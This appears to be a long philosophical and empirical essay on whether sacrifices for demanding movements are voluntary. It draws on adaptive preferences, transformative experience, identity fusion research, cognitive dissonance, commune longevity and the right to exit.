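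The disagreement matters in movements too. A member who hands over her inheritance and says she is glad to do it may have stopped caring about money because she could never keep any. Or she may care about it a great deal and have worked out that she must give it up to keep her home. Talking to her about her values might help in the first case, but in the second she needs somewhere else to live.

### Calling other people's choices adaptive

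The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to misuse, because an outsider can apply it to any choice they find unattractive. Many disabled people say their lives are going well, and others dismiss this as coping. A hostile visitor to a convent may take a nun's warm description of her life there as further evidence that she has adapted. Terlazzo argues that an acceptable account of adaptive preferences has to be respectful to the people it describes, and that Nussbaum's is respectful in only one of the two ways they are owed.

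Ines and her brother can also make this accusation against each other without offering any evidence. He might say that she has talked herself into liking a small flat, and she could answer that he has talked himself into thinking aid doesn't work because he can't face giving up his large flat.

Elster's definition helps here because it concerns how a preference formed, not whether it is strange. Someone who calls a preference adaptive has to identify an option the person couldn't have and give some reason to think they stopped wanting it because they couldn't have it. Ines could have kept her $40,000 and had months to change her mind, so her brother can't easily identify such an option. Khader's account also requires that the preference get in the way of a decent life. Living in a small flat doesn't do that, although going without medical care might.

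### "I can do no other"

Some committed people say they have no choice and are proud of it. The usual example is Martin Luther, who refused in 1521 to take back his criticisms of the Church and supposedly said, "Here I stand, I can do no other." *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* observes that we don't regard this inability as a defect and that it seems to add weight to the decision. We would react very differently to an alcoholic who said the same about a drink.

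Frankfurt explains the difference by whether the power that moves a person is their own. An addiction overpowers a person from outside their will. Love, which for him can be of an ideal or a group as well as a person, may be just as irresistible, but the lover is wholeheartedly behind it, so the power they can't resist is their own. Frankfurt even thinks that being rational involves finding some actions unthinkable. If someone had to weigh up whether to destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger, something would be wrong with them even if they decided against it.

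A critic will say that a successful indoctrinator would want a member to feel exactly this. If a group teaches Clara to find it unthinkable to refuse the leader, she will wholeheartedly endorse her obedience and describe it in Luther's words. Her sincerity counts in favour of her freedom on Frankfurt's account, but the critic sees it as a measure of how completely the group has indoctrinated her.

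Frankfurt has a partial reply. He says that love can be misguided when its object isn't what the lover thought it was, so Clara's devotion is open to correction if the leader is a fraud. He also assumes for simplicity that lovers are never ambivalent, but admits that real people usually are. A member who says "I can do no other" but lies awake wishing she could is not wholehearted in his sense. Neither point applies to a member who knows the facts and has no doubts.

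Just before the famous "Here I stand" line, Luther reportedly said he would take nothing back unless Scripture or clear reason convinced him that he was wrong. He couldn't give way to pressure, but he thought an argument could change his mind, unlike someone who finds even considering the argument unthinkable and leaves the room when it starts.

Openness to counterarguments would be a bad test for love of a person, since nobody expects a mother to consider arguments against loving her son. It suits a movement's cause much better, because a cause usually rests on claims about the world, such as that nets prevent malaria or that a disaster is coming. Clara may simply be someone who can't stop caring about humanity, but if she can't consider whether the asteroid exists, the critic has a strong case.

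### When the convert approves

Many people change a great deal when they join a movement and are glad of it afterwards. In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. This person's friends and relatives have all become vampires and say it is the best thing that ever happened to them. Nobody can know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, and becoming one would change a person's preferences.

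Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches something that can't be learned any other way and changes a person's core preferences. The lecture *At the Still Point of the Turning World* (Paul, 2022) describes Karl Marlantes, an American Marine who fought in Vietnam, lost his naive ideas about honour and patriotism, and came to find nobility in self-sacrifice. When he left in 1968, he couldn't have known what war would be like or what he would value after it, so he couldn't weigh up the change in advance.

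The veteran isn't in a neutral position either. In *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, Blanchard and Paul discuss converts who have learned no new facts but see the old ones differently. Such a convert may be unable to imagine holding her earlier outlook again. They argue that she should treat her former self like any equally well-informed person who disagrees with her, because she has no independent way to tell whether her outlook has improved or worsened.

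They also discuss Daniel Garber's worry about Pascal's advice to start practising a religion in the hope of coming to believe it. The practice may produce belief whether or not God exists, and either way the belief will seem reasonable to the person who holds it. Likewise, if Martin lives among members and gives away what he has, the cause may come to seem worth it to him even if it isn't.

The better a group is at getting converts to approve of having joined, the less their approval shows that joining was good for them. As an invented example, suppose 90% of people approve afterwards if joining was good for them, and 80% approve if it was bad for them. Before we ask a particular convert, we think joining was equally likely to have been good or bad for her. If she approves, the probability that it was good for her rises only from 50% to 53%. If she regrets it, the probability that it was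 bad for her rises from 50% to 67%.

Regret is also hard to interpret when it comes from someone who has left a movement, because that person may have been through a second conversion. Blanchard and Paul apply their argument to people who lose a faith as well as those who find one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an open question whether transformation can also make people lose access to what their earlier experiences were like. If it can, a man who now finds his years in a movement monstrous may be unable to remember properly why he was happy there.

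We can't simply trust the earlier self either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should consider him to have ceased to exist. If we side with him, it is probably because we like his ideals. If a young miser told his wife to disown any later self who began giving money away, we would hope that she ignored him.

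A recruit could find out how many members are in debt or ill without deciding whether their present outlook or the one they would have after joining is correct. Bloom (2019), in *Arguing with the Vampire*, disagrees with Paul about how much data from other people should guide such a choice. Paul objects that someone who chooses only on the basis of other people's reports isn't choosing authentically. That loss of authenticity seems minor if the alternative is to trust members' assurances that joining is good.

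How a person's values change also matters. Agnes Callard describes people who aspire to a value they don't yet fully grasp, like a beginner who wants to learn to appreciate wine. If Ines had wanted for years to be more generous and sought out people to teach her, then her new values developed from a goal she already had. Beth, by contrast, had considered and rejected the values that the brainwashers gave her.

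Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends that people who aren't sure what they want to become make the change gradual and reversible, as couples do when they live together before marrying. But small steps can also lead someone to a commitment he would have refused at the start. If Martin gives up his flat in March, his job in June and his savings in September, he has three chances to stop, but each is harder to take than the last.

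## Experiments on group loyalty and willingness to sacrifice

Suppose Martin gave up his flat for a movement in March and his job in June. Whether he gives up his savings in September may depend on how close he feels to the other members and how hard it would be to admit that the first two sacrifices were mistakes. Psychologists have studied both influences, but most of their experiments measure only what people say they would sacrifice.

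### Feeling one with a group

Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group in which personal and group identity reinforce each other. The psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez began discussing the idea in 2005. Swann et al. (2024) recall in *Comprehensive Identity Fusion Theory* that the two wanted to understand the terrorists who had attacked New York in 2001 and Madrid in 2004.

The simplest measure of fusion uses five drawings of a small circle, which stands for the person, and a large circle, which stands for the group. The circles are separate in the first drawing and overlap more in each one after it, until the small circle is entirely inside the large one in the last. People who choose the last drawing count as fused. In early research, about 40% of Spaniards chose it for their country, compared with 20% of Americans.

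Swann and Gómez think that people who are fused with a group keep a strong sense of self and draw on it when they act for the group. In some of their experiments, fused people were as willing to take extreme action for the group after being reminded of their personal identity as after being reminded of the group. The reminder of personal identity had no significant effect on other people. These results count against the older view that people make great sacrifices for a group when they stop thinking of themselves as individuals. They don't show that devoted members are free, because a group can also deceive people who have a strong sense of self.

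In *Dying and Killing for One's Group*, Swann et al. (2010) tested what fused people say they would sacrifice for their group. They used versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In four online experiments, 506 Spaniards imagined that they could jump to their deaths in front of a runaway trolley or a train.

| What the jump would achieve | Participants | Fused people who would jump | Others who would jump |
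|---|---|---|---|
| Save five Spaniards | 62 | 75% | 24% |
| Save five Europeans | 207 | 63% | 24% |
| Save five Europeans or five Americans, but not both | 66 | 88% | 10% |
| Kill five terrorists, in place of another Spaniard who is about to jump | 171 | 63% | 4% |

Nobody chose to die for the Americans. Scores on a standard questionnaire about how strongly people identified with Spain didn't predict any of these answers once the researchers accounted for fusion.

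In the terrorist scenario, set just after the Madrid bombings, another man is ready to jump, so the terrorists will die whatever the participant does. Most fused people said they would push him aside and jump themselves. Swann et al. conclude that fused people want to be personally involved. That may be right, but some participants may have just wanted to save the other man's life.

*How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations* (Varmann, Kruse and colleagues, 2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The average correlation between fusion and support for extreme action on a group's behalf was about 0.5, so differences in fusion account statistically for about a quarter of the differences in people's answers. The correlation varied greatly between studies. Correcting for publication bias lowered the average only to 0.46.

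There are reasons to discount this figure somewhat. Most of the results came from Spain, and most studies measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so they can't show which causes the other. Some of the researchers also helped develop the theory. The most common measure of fusion is a questionnaire on which people rate statements such as "I make my country strong", and one item, about doing more for the group than other members would, is already close to a promise of sacrifice. The correlation was 0.52 with the questionnaire and 0.41 with the drawings, as we would expect if the wording inflates it a little.

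Fusion also predicted extreme answers better than ordinary group identification did (0.50 versus 0.37). This advantage appeared only in published studies, though the difference between published and unpublished studies was less clear among those that measured both fusion and identification.

### Suffering together

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse thinks people often become fused by going through something painful together. In 2011 Whitehouse's team surveyed 179 members of Libyan battalions fighting Muammar Gaddafi's government. When they had to choose the group they were most fused with, 45% of frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of members who provided support away from the front. The fighters may have become closer through combat, or members who already felt closest to their comrades may have volunteered for the front.

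Whitehouse and colleagues later looked for the same pattern in less extreme settings. In *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, they report that shared pain was associated with fusion in groups that included military veterans, college fraternities, football fans and martial artists. They also model mathematically how this tendency could have evolved if people made great sacrifices only for those who had shared their past experiences. According to *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection*, shared pain leads to fusion because people think about it afterwards and come to see it as part of who they are.

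Until recently, researchers knew little about how long the effect lasts. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, surveyed 22,826 Spaniards between 2017 and 2022. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with Spain was 2.31 in 2019, rose to 2.72 in the first year of the pandemic, and fell to 2.21 by 2022. In Ukraine, on a scale from 0 to 1, average fusion with the country was 0.71 shortly before the Russian invasion of 2022, 0.89 just after it began, and 0.72 eight months later. Fusion with democracy followed the same course.

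Each survey questioned different people, so we can't tell from these figures how any individual changed. The Spanish average stayed below the middle of the scale even at its peak, which suggests that most people who felt closer to their country were still not fused with it. Bautista and colleagues also ran an experiment in which students recalled either the worst months of the pandemic or an ordinary journey. Fusion averaged 2.59 in the first group and 2.37 in the second. The researchers report a highly significant difference, but the averages and spreads they give imply a much weaker result, so I would put more weight on the surveys.

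If shared suffering raises loyalty only for a time, a member who would give everything if asked during a crisis might give much less if asked a year later, even if only their feeling of loyalty had changed.

### Fighters and sacred values

Scott Atran, an anthropologist who studies terrorism and war, believes that fusion with a group only partly explains willingness to sacrifice. He and Gómez add sacred values, values that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. They call someone who is fused with a group and shares its sacred values a "devoted actor".

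*The devoted actor's will to fight* (Gómez et al., 2017) reports interviews from early 2016 with 56 fighters in northern Iraq who had fought the Islamic State (ISIS) for the village of Kudilah. They were 19 soldiers of the Kurdish regional government, 17 Kurds from the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. Many of the Kurds held Kurdish independence or identity sacred, while the Arabs most often named the unity of Iraq as sacred.

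Each fighter saw circles on a screen that represented himself, a group he was fused with and one of his sacred values. When the group and the value moved apart, he had to drag his own circle to one of them. About 59% of the fighters chose at least one value over their own family. In an online study of 545 Spaniards, more than 77% of those who faced this choice chose their family. In both studies, people who chose the value also said they would make greater sacrifices for it.

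The fighters' "costly sacrifices" score is a poor measure of self-sacrifice. It counted how many of five things a fighter would do for his values: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, and torture women and children. Some of these are serious sacrifices for the fighter, but others mainly harm his victims. A man willing to die for his country but unwilling to harm anyone else would score lower than one willing to do all five.

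Holding a value sacred is not in itself a sign of manipulation, since most parents would refuse to name a price for their child. Like Luther, a fighter may refuse to compromise on Kurdish independence and still listen to an argument that a particular battle won't bring independence closer.

The fighters' willingness to sacrifice was also correlated with how strong they thought their side's convictions were compared with those of ISIS, but not reliably with their estimates of manpower and weapons. Gómez et al. take this as evidence that fighters do not simply weigh costs and benefits, though a fighter who does weigh them might reasonably think that the more determined side is more likely to win.

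Atran and Whitehouse's teams have debated whether people die for their comrades or for a cause. *Devoted actors sacrifice for close comrades and sacred cause*, a reply to the Libyan study, argues that both matter. The answer affects whether a member is free to leave. Evidence that the cause is mistaken might persuade Martin to go if he is there mainly for the cause, but if he is there mainly for his friends, he could lose all faith in the cause and still find it almost impossible to leave.

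*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* compared sacred values, moral conviction and fusion with a cause in six online surveys. All three correlated with approval of fighting and dying for the cause, and fusion predicted it best. That may be only because psychologists have a better questionnaire for fusion than for the other two.

### Wanting to matter

Some people may be ready to sacrifice before they have a group or a cause. Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist who studies extremism, argues that people need to feel that they matter and deserve respect. Humiliation and failure can make this need stronger. He thinks people turn to extreme sacrifice when the need is strong, they believe a story in which sacrifice satisfies it, and the people around them share that belief and honour those who act on it.

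For *The Psychology of Martyrdom* (2014), Jocelyn Bélanger and colleagues developed a questionnaire about willingness to suffer and die for a cause and used it in eight studies with more than 2,900 people, including a sample of terrorists. In later experiments by Michelle Dugas, Bélanger, Kruglanski and others, people who had experienced a loss of significance, such as a failure, expressed more willingness to sacrifice themselves for a cause.

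Almost everyone fails or feels humiliated at some point, but very few become martyrs. Kruglanski's theory also allows the threat of losing significance, or the chance of gaining some, to have the same effect as a loss, so it is hard to imagine a martyr whose life story wouldn't fit the theory.

Wanting to matter is an ordinary motive, and it doesn't make a choice less free. Ines may have felt it when she gave her savings, and many nurses and teachers presumably felt it when they chose their work. But a group can exploit this wish. If the organisers belittled Martin for weeks and then hinted that a large gift would restore their respect, they would be creating the need the gift was supposed to satisfy.

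### Saying and doing

In the experiment about saving five Spaniards, 27 of the 62 participants said they would jump. It is hard to believe that 44% of any ordinary group of students would kill themselves to save five strangers. People risk nothing by answering such questions, and they may be describing the person they hope they are.

*The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* surveyed campaigners at demonstrations over Britain's departure from the European Union. It found that more than 70% were fused with their group, and that people who had campaigned longer were more willing to die or use violence for the group. But these answers were also hypothetical. In a 2018 experiment, Dries Bostyn and colleagues told students that they could let five mice receive an electric shock or divert it to one mouse. The students' answers to imaginary trolley problems did not predict their choices, though no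 shock was delivered.

Some evidence comes from actual behaviour, though the sacrifices were small. Fused people have, for example, donated more of their own money to a group member in need and written letters of support after the Boston Marathon bombing.

The fighters in Iraq were risking their lives, and 29 of the 56 had battle wounds. The wounded fighters said they would make greater sacrifices, which Gómez et al. treat as a sign that what fighters say matches what they do. But being wounded depends partly on luck, and it may change what a person is willing to say. Someone who has lost the use of an arm for a cause has a reason to insist that the cause is worth it. The study also had to leave out some fighters who died or were wounded before their interviews.

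People who commit themselves in small steps may also end up giving more than they once said they would.

### Small steps and hard beginnings

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Only 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed about two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. The usual explanation is that agreeing to the small request made people see themselves as the sort of person who supports road safety. Later experiments have found a much smaller effect on average.

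Nobody forced these householders, and each could have refused the second sign as easily as the first. But their freedom is at risk when someone plans from the start to ask for the large sign and doesn't tell them, because they can't judge the whole plan before taking the first step.

A difficult initiation may also increase loyalty to a group. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and others read nothing. All of them then heard a recording of the group, which the experimenters had made as dull as possible. The women who had the embarrassing initiation rated the discussion and its participants more highly than the others did.

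In a 1966 follow-up, Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson used electric shocks instead, and found that severe shocks made people like a group more only if the shocks were required for joining. This suggests that pain alone didn't cause the effect. But field evidence gives the theory less support. Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed 126 recruits to an American fraternity through months of hazing and found little sign that harsher treatment made them more attached to one another.

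### Cognitive dissonance

Aronson and Mills explained their result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. A woman who thinks "I went through that to get in" and "this group is boring" can ease the discomfort by deciding that the group is interesting. The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory in 1957. If it were right, it would explain a good deal about committed members, because the more Martin gives up, the more he would need to believe that the cause deserved it.

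In the best-known test, from 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tedious tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who got $1 later rated their enjoyment of the tasks at 1.35, while those who got $20 rated it at −0.05. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify a lie, whereas students who had lied for $1 had to persuade themselves that what they had said was partly true.

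Psychologists call this method induced compliance. In later versions, participants write an essay against their own opinion, and the experimenter either stresses that they are free to refuse or tells them to write it. The theory predicts that people change their minds more when they feel they have a choice. A manipulative group could use this by pressing Martin to give while constantly reminding him that it is up to him.

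Vaidis et al. (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated such an experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Stressing that participants had a choice made no significant difference to their opinions. People who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral, but this may be because they had just been thinking of arguments for it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis says the results cast doubt on whether the method provides robust evidence for dissonance.

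Replying to other researchers' commentary on the failed replication, Sleegers et al. (2024) argued in *When replication fails* that dissonance research more broadly suffers from small samples and a lack of open data. The theory could still be true, since induced compliance is only one way to test it. But we can no longer be confident that members who feel free to refuse will talk themselves into stronger belief than members who feel they had to obey. Asking recruits to argue for the movement might change their minds whether or not they feel free to refuse.

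### When Prophecy Fails

Dissonance theory is famous largely because of a story about a small religious group. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that committed members kept their faith after no saucer came and began trying much harder to win converts.

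Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's account of Dorothy Martin's group is false and that the researchers knew it. The group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August, and a magazine printed it in September. The group broke up soon after the failure. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the 24 books of her later teachings don't defend or describe the prophecy.

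The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin had declared Riecken "the favorite son of the Most God", and the group called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to appear, Riecken told Laughead that he was losing his faith and begged for help. Laughead, who had lost his job over the prophecy, replied that he had "cut every bridge" and couldn't allow himself to doubt. He was trying to comfort a man he thought had a special spiritual role, so his reply is weaker evidence of dissonance than it seems. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and wrote a new message crediting the group's goodness with preventing the flood.

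Some of Kelly's evidence is weaker than the rest. Several of the attempts to win converts that Kelly cites took place on 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier predicted time, so Festinger could count them as responses to failure. The letters and articles from the spring and summer don't have this weakness. Martin and the Laugheads also continued to believe in messages from aliens, though they had held such beliefs before the prophecy. In a forum thread, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one commenter suspects Kelly of exaggerating the discrepancy but says they have read neither the book nor the archive.

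Other researchers have also failed to find the increase in recruiting that Festinger described. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse didn't happen, and its members did not start looking for converts. Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions reduced their efforts to recruit. A movement whose prediction fails may well lose members, even if they have given up a great deal for it.

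### What would show manipulation

Manipulative groups can use the processes in this research, but the same processes operate where hardly anyone suspects manipulation. As *Anti-social behavior and soccer identities* notes, many of us are probably fused with our families. Identical twins are more fused with each other than other twins are, and more willing to sacrifice themselves for each other. Armies rely on shared hardship, and many good causes begin by asking supporters for something small. *Fusing concept to theory* points out that strong commitment to a group can lead to peaceful action as well as violence. So even if Martin is fused with the movement, has suffered alongside its members and started with a small gift, it doesn't follow that anyone manipulated him.

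Suppose a lifeboat crew trains at night in freezing water, and one member later drowns trying to save a stranger. The training probably made her more loyal to the crew, and that loyalty may be part of why she went out. But the training also taught her how to survive in cold water. She knew the work was dangerous when she joined, and she could have left after any session without losing much.

Now suppose the organisers keep recruits awake for two nights, describe this as a meditation exercise, and ask for their savings on the second morning. The shared hardship may create as much loyalty as the crew's training does. But the organisers lie about its purpose and ask for money when the recruits are least able to think clearly, which points to manipulation. How they treat anyone who refuses would also matter.

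The organisers' plans would also be useful evidence. If their notes from March show that they already meant to ask Martin for his savings in September and had agreed not to tell him, then they used the small steps to keep him from judging everything they would ask of him as a whole. If they had told him in March what members usually end up giving, the same steps would have been a fair way for him to find out whether he wanted that life.

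They could also offer to return his money a year later, when any feeling left over from a shared crisis had had time to fade. If he took it back, there would be good reason to doubt that the gift had ever reflected his settled judgment. If he refused, that would be some evidence that he stood by the gift, though he might also refuse to avoid admitting he had been wrong.

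## Costly membership and the freedom to leave

Some very demanding groups have lasted for centuries, while easygoing ones can fall apart within a year, even though we might expect a movement that asks for its members' savings to find it harder to keep them than one that asks for an evening a month. *Religious Clubs* (Carvalho, 2018) gives the example of the Summer of Love in 1967, when students squatted in San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury district and gave away food, clothing and medical care. The students came back the next year, but they were joined by people who cared only about the free food and housing, and the movement collapsed.

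Economists use the term "free riders" for people who take a group's benefits without contributing. Even the Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, had some. Stark's *The Martyrs* describes the "winter Shakers", who joined in late autumn for food and shelter and left when work was easier to find.

### How communes kept their members

In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), the sociologist Rosabeth Kanter studied 30 American utopian communes from before the Civil War and asked why nine lasted at least 25 years while the others failed sooner. She distinguished three kinds of commitment and two processes that build each kind.

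| Commitment to | Process | Typical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in the group | Sacrifice | Giving up alcohol, meat or sex |
| Staying in the group | Investment | Handing over property and years of work |
| The other members | Renunciation | Loosening ties to outsiders, and sometimes to one's own spouse and children |
| The other members | Communion | Working, eating and worshipping together |
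| The group's rules | Mortification | Confessing faults and hearing criticism from other members |
| The group's rules | Surrender | Accepting the authority of a leader or doctrine |

The communes that lasted generally used more of these practices than the ones that failed. But a commune can last because its members are happy or because leaving is too hard for them, and Kanter counts both as success. Investment and renunciation in particular work partly by making it harder to leave.

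### Why a strict rule can pay

The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained the success of strict groups without assuming that their members are irrational. In his model, set out in *Sacrifice and stigma* (1992), members enjoy what a religion produces more when the others take part fully. A hymn, for example, sounds better in a full church where everyone sings. Strange rules about dress, diet or entertainment can help by putting off people who don't much want to belong and by leaving those who do join with less to do elsewhere. Stark points out that people who aren't allowed to go to dances, taverns or the cinema will look forward to the church social.

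Suppose ten people run a farm together. The farm triples whatever they put in and divides it equally, so each member receives three times the average contribution. Five members put in 10 each and five put in nothing. The average is 5, so everyone receives 15. Each contributor comes out ahead by 5, and each free rider by 15.

The farm then bans outside jobs and evenings in town. Each contributor loses only 8 from the ban, because contributors rarely went to town anyway, but each free rider loses 26. A free rider who stays now nets −11, so they start to leave. Even the last one, sharing the farm with five contributors, would receive only 25, which is less than the 26 he loses. Once all five free riders have gone, the average contribution is 10 and each remaining member receives 30. After giving 10 and losing 8 to the ban, each nets 12.

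The ban makes the original ten worse off as a group, since their combined gain falls from 100 to 60. Expelling the free riders without a ban would be even better for the contributors, who would each net 20. But the farm's members may not know who the free riders are, and the ban leads them to leave voluntarily.

A contributor who knew all these figures would choose the strict farm over the easygoing one without being deceived or pressured, because 12 is more than 5. This is why Stark calls an expensive religion "a good bargain" for many people. He says Mormons give their church a tenth of their income and a tenth of their time, which lets them provide generous social services to one another.

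Getting rid of the free riders doesn't remove the temptation to become one. A member of the strict farm who stopped giving would still receive 24 and lose only 8 to the ban, netting 16 instead of 12. She gets only 6 back from contributing 10, because she shares the proceeds with four others. She may give anyway because she believes in the farm. The ban could remove the temptation if it left her so few other uses for the 10 that keeping it was worth less than 6 to her.

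*Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2010) tested the theory in a laboratory, with no doctrine or leader. Each player in a group of four received ten tokens. A token was worth 1 to a player who kept it, while a token put in the common pot paid 0.40 to each of the four. If everyone gave all their tokens, each player earned 16, but a player who kept all ten while the others gave theirs earned 22.

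In another version, players could ask for a group in which kept tokens were worth less, down to about half their value. The researchers grouped people with similar preferences and set the value of kept tokens in each group to the average of its members' choices. If kept tokens are worth 0.55, someone who keeps everything while the others give earns 17.5, so holding back gains them little. But if nobody gives, each player earns 5.5 instead of 10. Players who chose high-sacrifice groups gave more and could expect to earn somewhat more, though with a greater risk of losing out.

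People will sometimes choose a sacrifice whose only effect is to make cooperation easier. The players gave up very little, though, and none of them had to decide whether to leave a group they had belonged to for ten years.

### Do demanding groups last longer?

The anthropologist Richard Sosis reported in 2000 that 39% of religious communes founded in nineteenth-century America were still going after twenty years, compared with 6% of secular ones. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, looked at the rules and rituals of 83 communes from the period. Communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer if they were religious, but not if they were secular.

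This is a problem for Iannaccone's model, because nothing in the farm example depends on religion. A ban on coffee ought to deter free riders whether or not anyone believes God forbids it. Sosis argues that rules that demand sacrifice work best when people hold them sacred. In the model, a rule screens out free riders only if they mind it more than committed members do. Committed members of a secular commune might mind a pointless ban as much as free riders do.

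More recent evidence suggests a smaller role for religion. Bader, Mencken and Parker's *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006) analysed 454 modern American communes and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival after controlling for other factors. Survival depended on how many people lived in the commune, whether it owned its land and how long it had already lasted. The paper notes that most earlier findings came from simple comparisons without such controls. Some of the religious communes' advantage in the nineteenth century may therefore have come from size or property. Religion could also have mattered more then than it does now, since modern communes are quite different.

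Groups may also be wrong to keep every free rider out. McBride (2015) argues that people often become willing to contribute only after they have taken part for a while, so a church has to let newcomers give little at first. Strict churches accept fewer of these newcomers, and the strictest accept hardly anyone except their own members' children, who never compared a strict church with a more lenient one.

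### What leaving costs

When the farm introduced its ban, each contributor lost some evenings in town and the chance of an outside job. Ten years later, a contributor has no savings of her own, no recent work history and few friends in town. Suppose life outside was worth 0 to her when she joined, on the scale I used above, and would now be worth −20. The farm had to offer her more than 0 to recruit her, but now it only has to offer more than −20 to keep her. The leaders could demand 30 from her instead of 10, keep the difference for themselves, and leave her with −8, and she would still be better off staying.

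The member joined freely, and staying is rational. But if she stays because life outside really has become unacceptable, then on Olsaretti's account she no longer stays voluntarily. Perhaps she should have foreseen this and weighed it before joining. That would have been difficult, because how much she would have to sacrifice depends partly on how the leaders behave once they know she can't easily leave.

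When a member would lose a lot by leaving a group, this affects how the group treats her, even if she never tries to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people in a declining organisation can either leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaint a chance to work. Without loyalty, the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

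But leaders listen to critics partly because critics might leave. Hirschman saw that an organisation is well protected against that threat if it can penalise members heavily for leaving. If a member has nowhere else to go, the farm's leaders can let her complain and change nothing. Hirschman also expected members who had gone through a lot to join, like the women in Aronson and Mills's initiation experiment, to be slow to admit that anything was wrong. Once they did, he thought, they might fight harder than other members to put it right.

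Leaving is not always hard, even when a group demands everything of its members. *The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006) reviews research on the new religious movements of the 1960s and 1970s and concludes that people who left, sometimes after years, had little difficulty returning to ordinary life. Iannaccone adds that these movements mostly attracted young, single, educated people who hadn't yet started careers. They gave up relatively little by joining, and many could go home to their parents or back to college. A woman who leaves at fifty, after thirty years without wages, would have a much harder time, and one who grew up in the group may have no earlier life to return to.

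### Is a right to leave enough?

Political philosophers have debated exit mainly in connection with religious and ethnic minorities. In a 1992 essay, Chandran Kukathas argued that a group has authority over its members only because they go along with it. He concluded that a liberal state should leave alone even a group that treats its members illiberally, provided they are free to leave. He added that this freedom means little unless a wider society will take them in. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas still regards membership as largely voluntary, since people stay because they want to.

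Kukathas doesn't think a high cost of leaving makes a person less free to leave. This view has some merit. If Ines's employer doubles her salary, quitting becomes much more expensive, but it would be odd to say that the pay rise had made her less free.

There is also a practical case for his view, because the state can make matters worse when it steps in. A woman whose husband and brothers go to prison for how they treated her may lose her income and her home. She may also love the community and not want anyone to rescue her from it.

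Susan Moller Okin (2002) argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* that a legal right to leave is often of little use to the people who need it most. She was concerned above all with girls, who in many traditional communities get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and learn that a good woman obeys. By the time a woman has a reason to leave, she may have three children and no way to earn a living, and it may not occur to her that someone like her could leave.

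A woman may want to stay in her community and have a say in how it treats women. Okin had already used Hirschman's argument in a 1989 book on the family, which pointed out that the spouse who would lose more from a divorce has less power within the marriage. Likewise, women have less power in a community if the men could manage outside it and they couldn't.

Kukathas could reply that someone has to decide what upbringing makes exit realistic. If the state decides, it will tell every minority how to raise its children, and it may do that badly. The Amish are a hard case. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. But the Amish baptise people only when they are old enough to choose, and generally don't shun those who leave before baptism. An unbaptised eighteen-year-old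 can therefore leave without losing her family, but she has to look for work with at most eight years of schooling.

Okin seems right that having a right to leave doesn't show that a member stays voluntarily if she has never had the education or confidence to use it. Kukathas's best arguments are about whether the state should intervene, and they could be correct even if many members have no realistic way out. Okin's worries about upbringing matter less at first for people who join as adults, such as Martin, who had already gone to school and held a job. They matter more as he spends years without outside work, and they apply fully to any children he raises in the group.

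### Ordinary losses and imposed ones

Leaving anything good is a loss. A monk who leaves his monastery after thirty years will miss the singing and the men he ate with every day. He would miss them even if the abbot wished him well and found him a flat, so these losses don't suggest that anyone was holding him there. But if the abbot forbids the other monks to write to him, the abbot is choosing to impose a further loss. A congregation does the same when it orders its members to shun people who leave.

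A useful test is whether a member who left would still lose the same thing if nobody in the group cared whether people left. This test is hardest to apply to rules that also serve another purpose. The farm's ban on outside jobs, for example, got rid of the free riders but also left the contributors with no work history.

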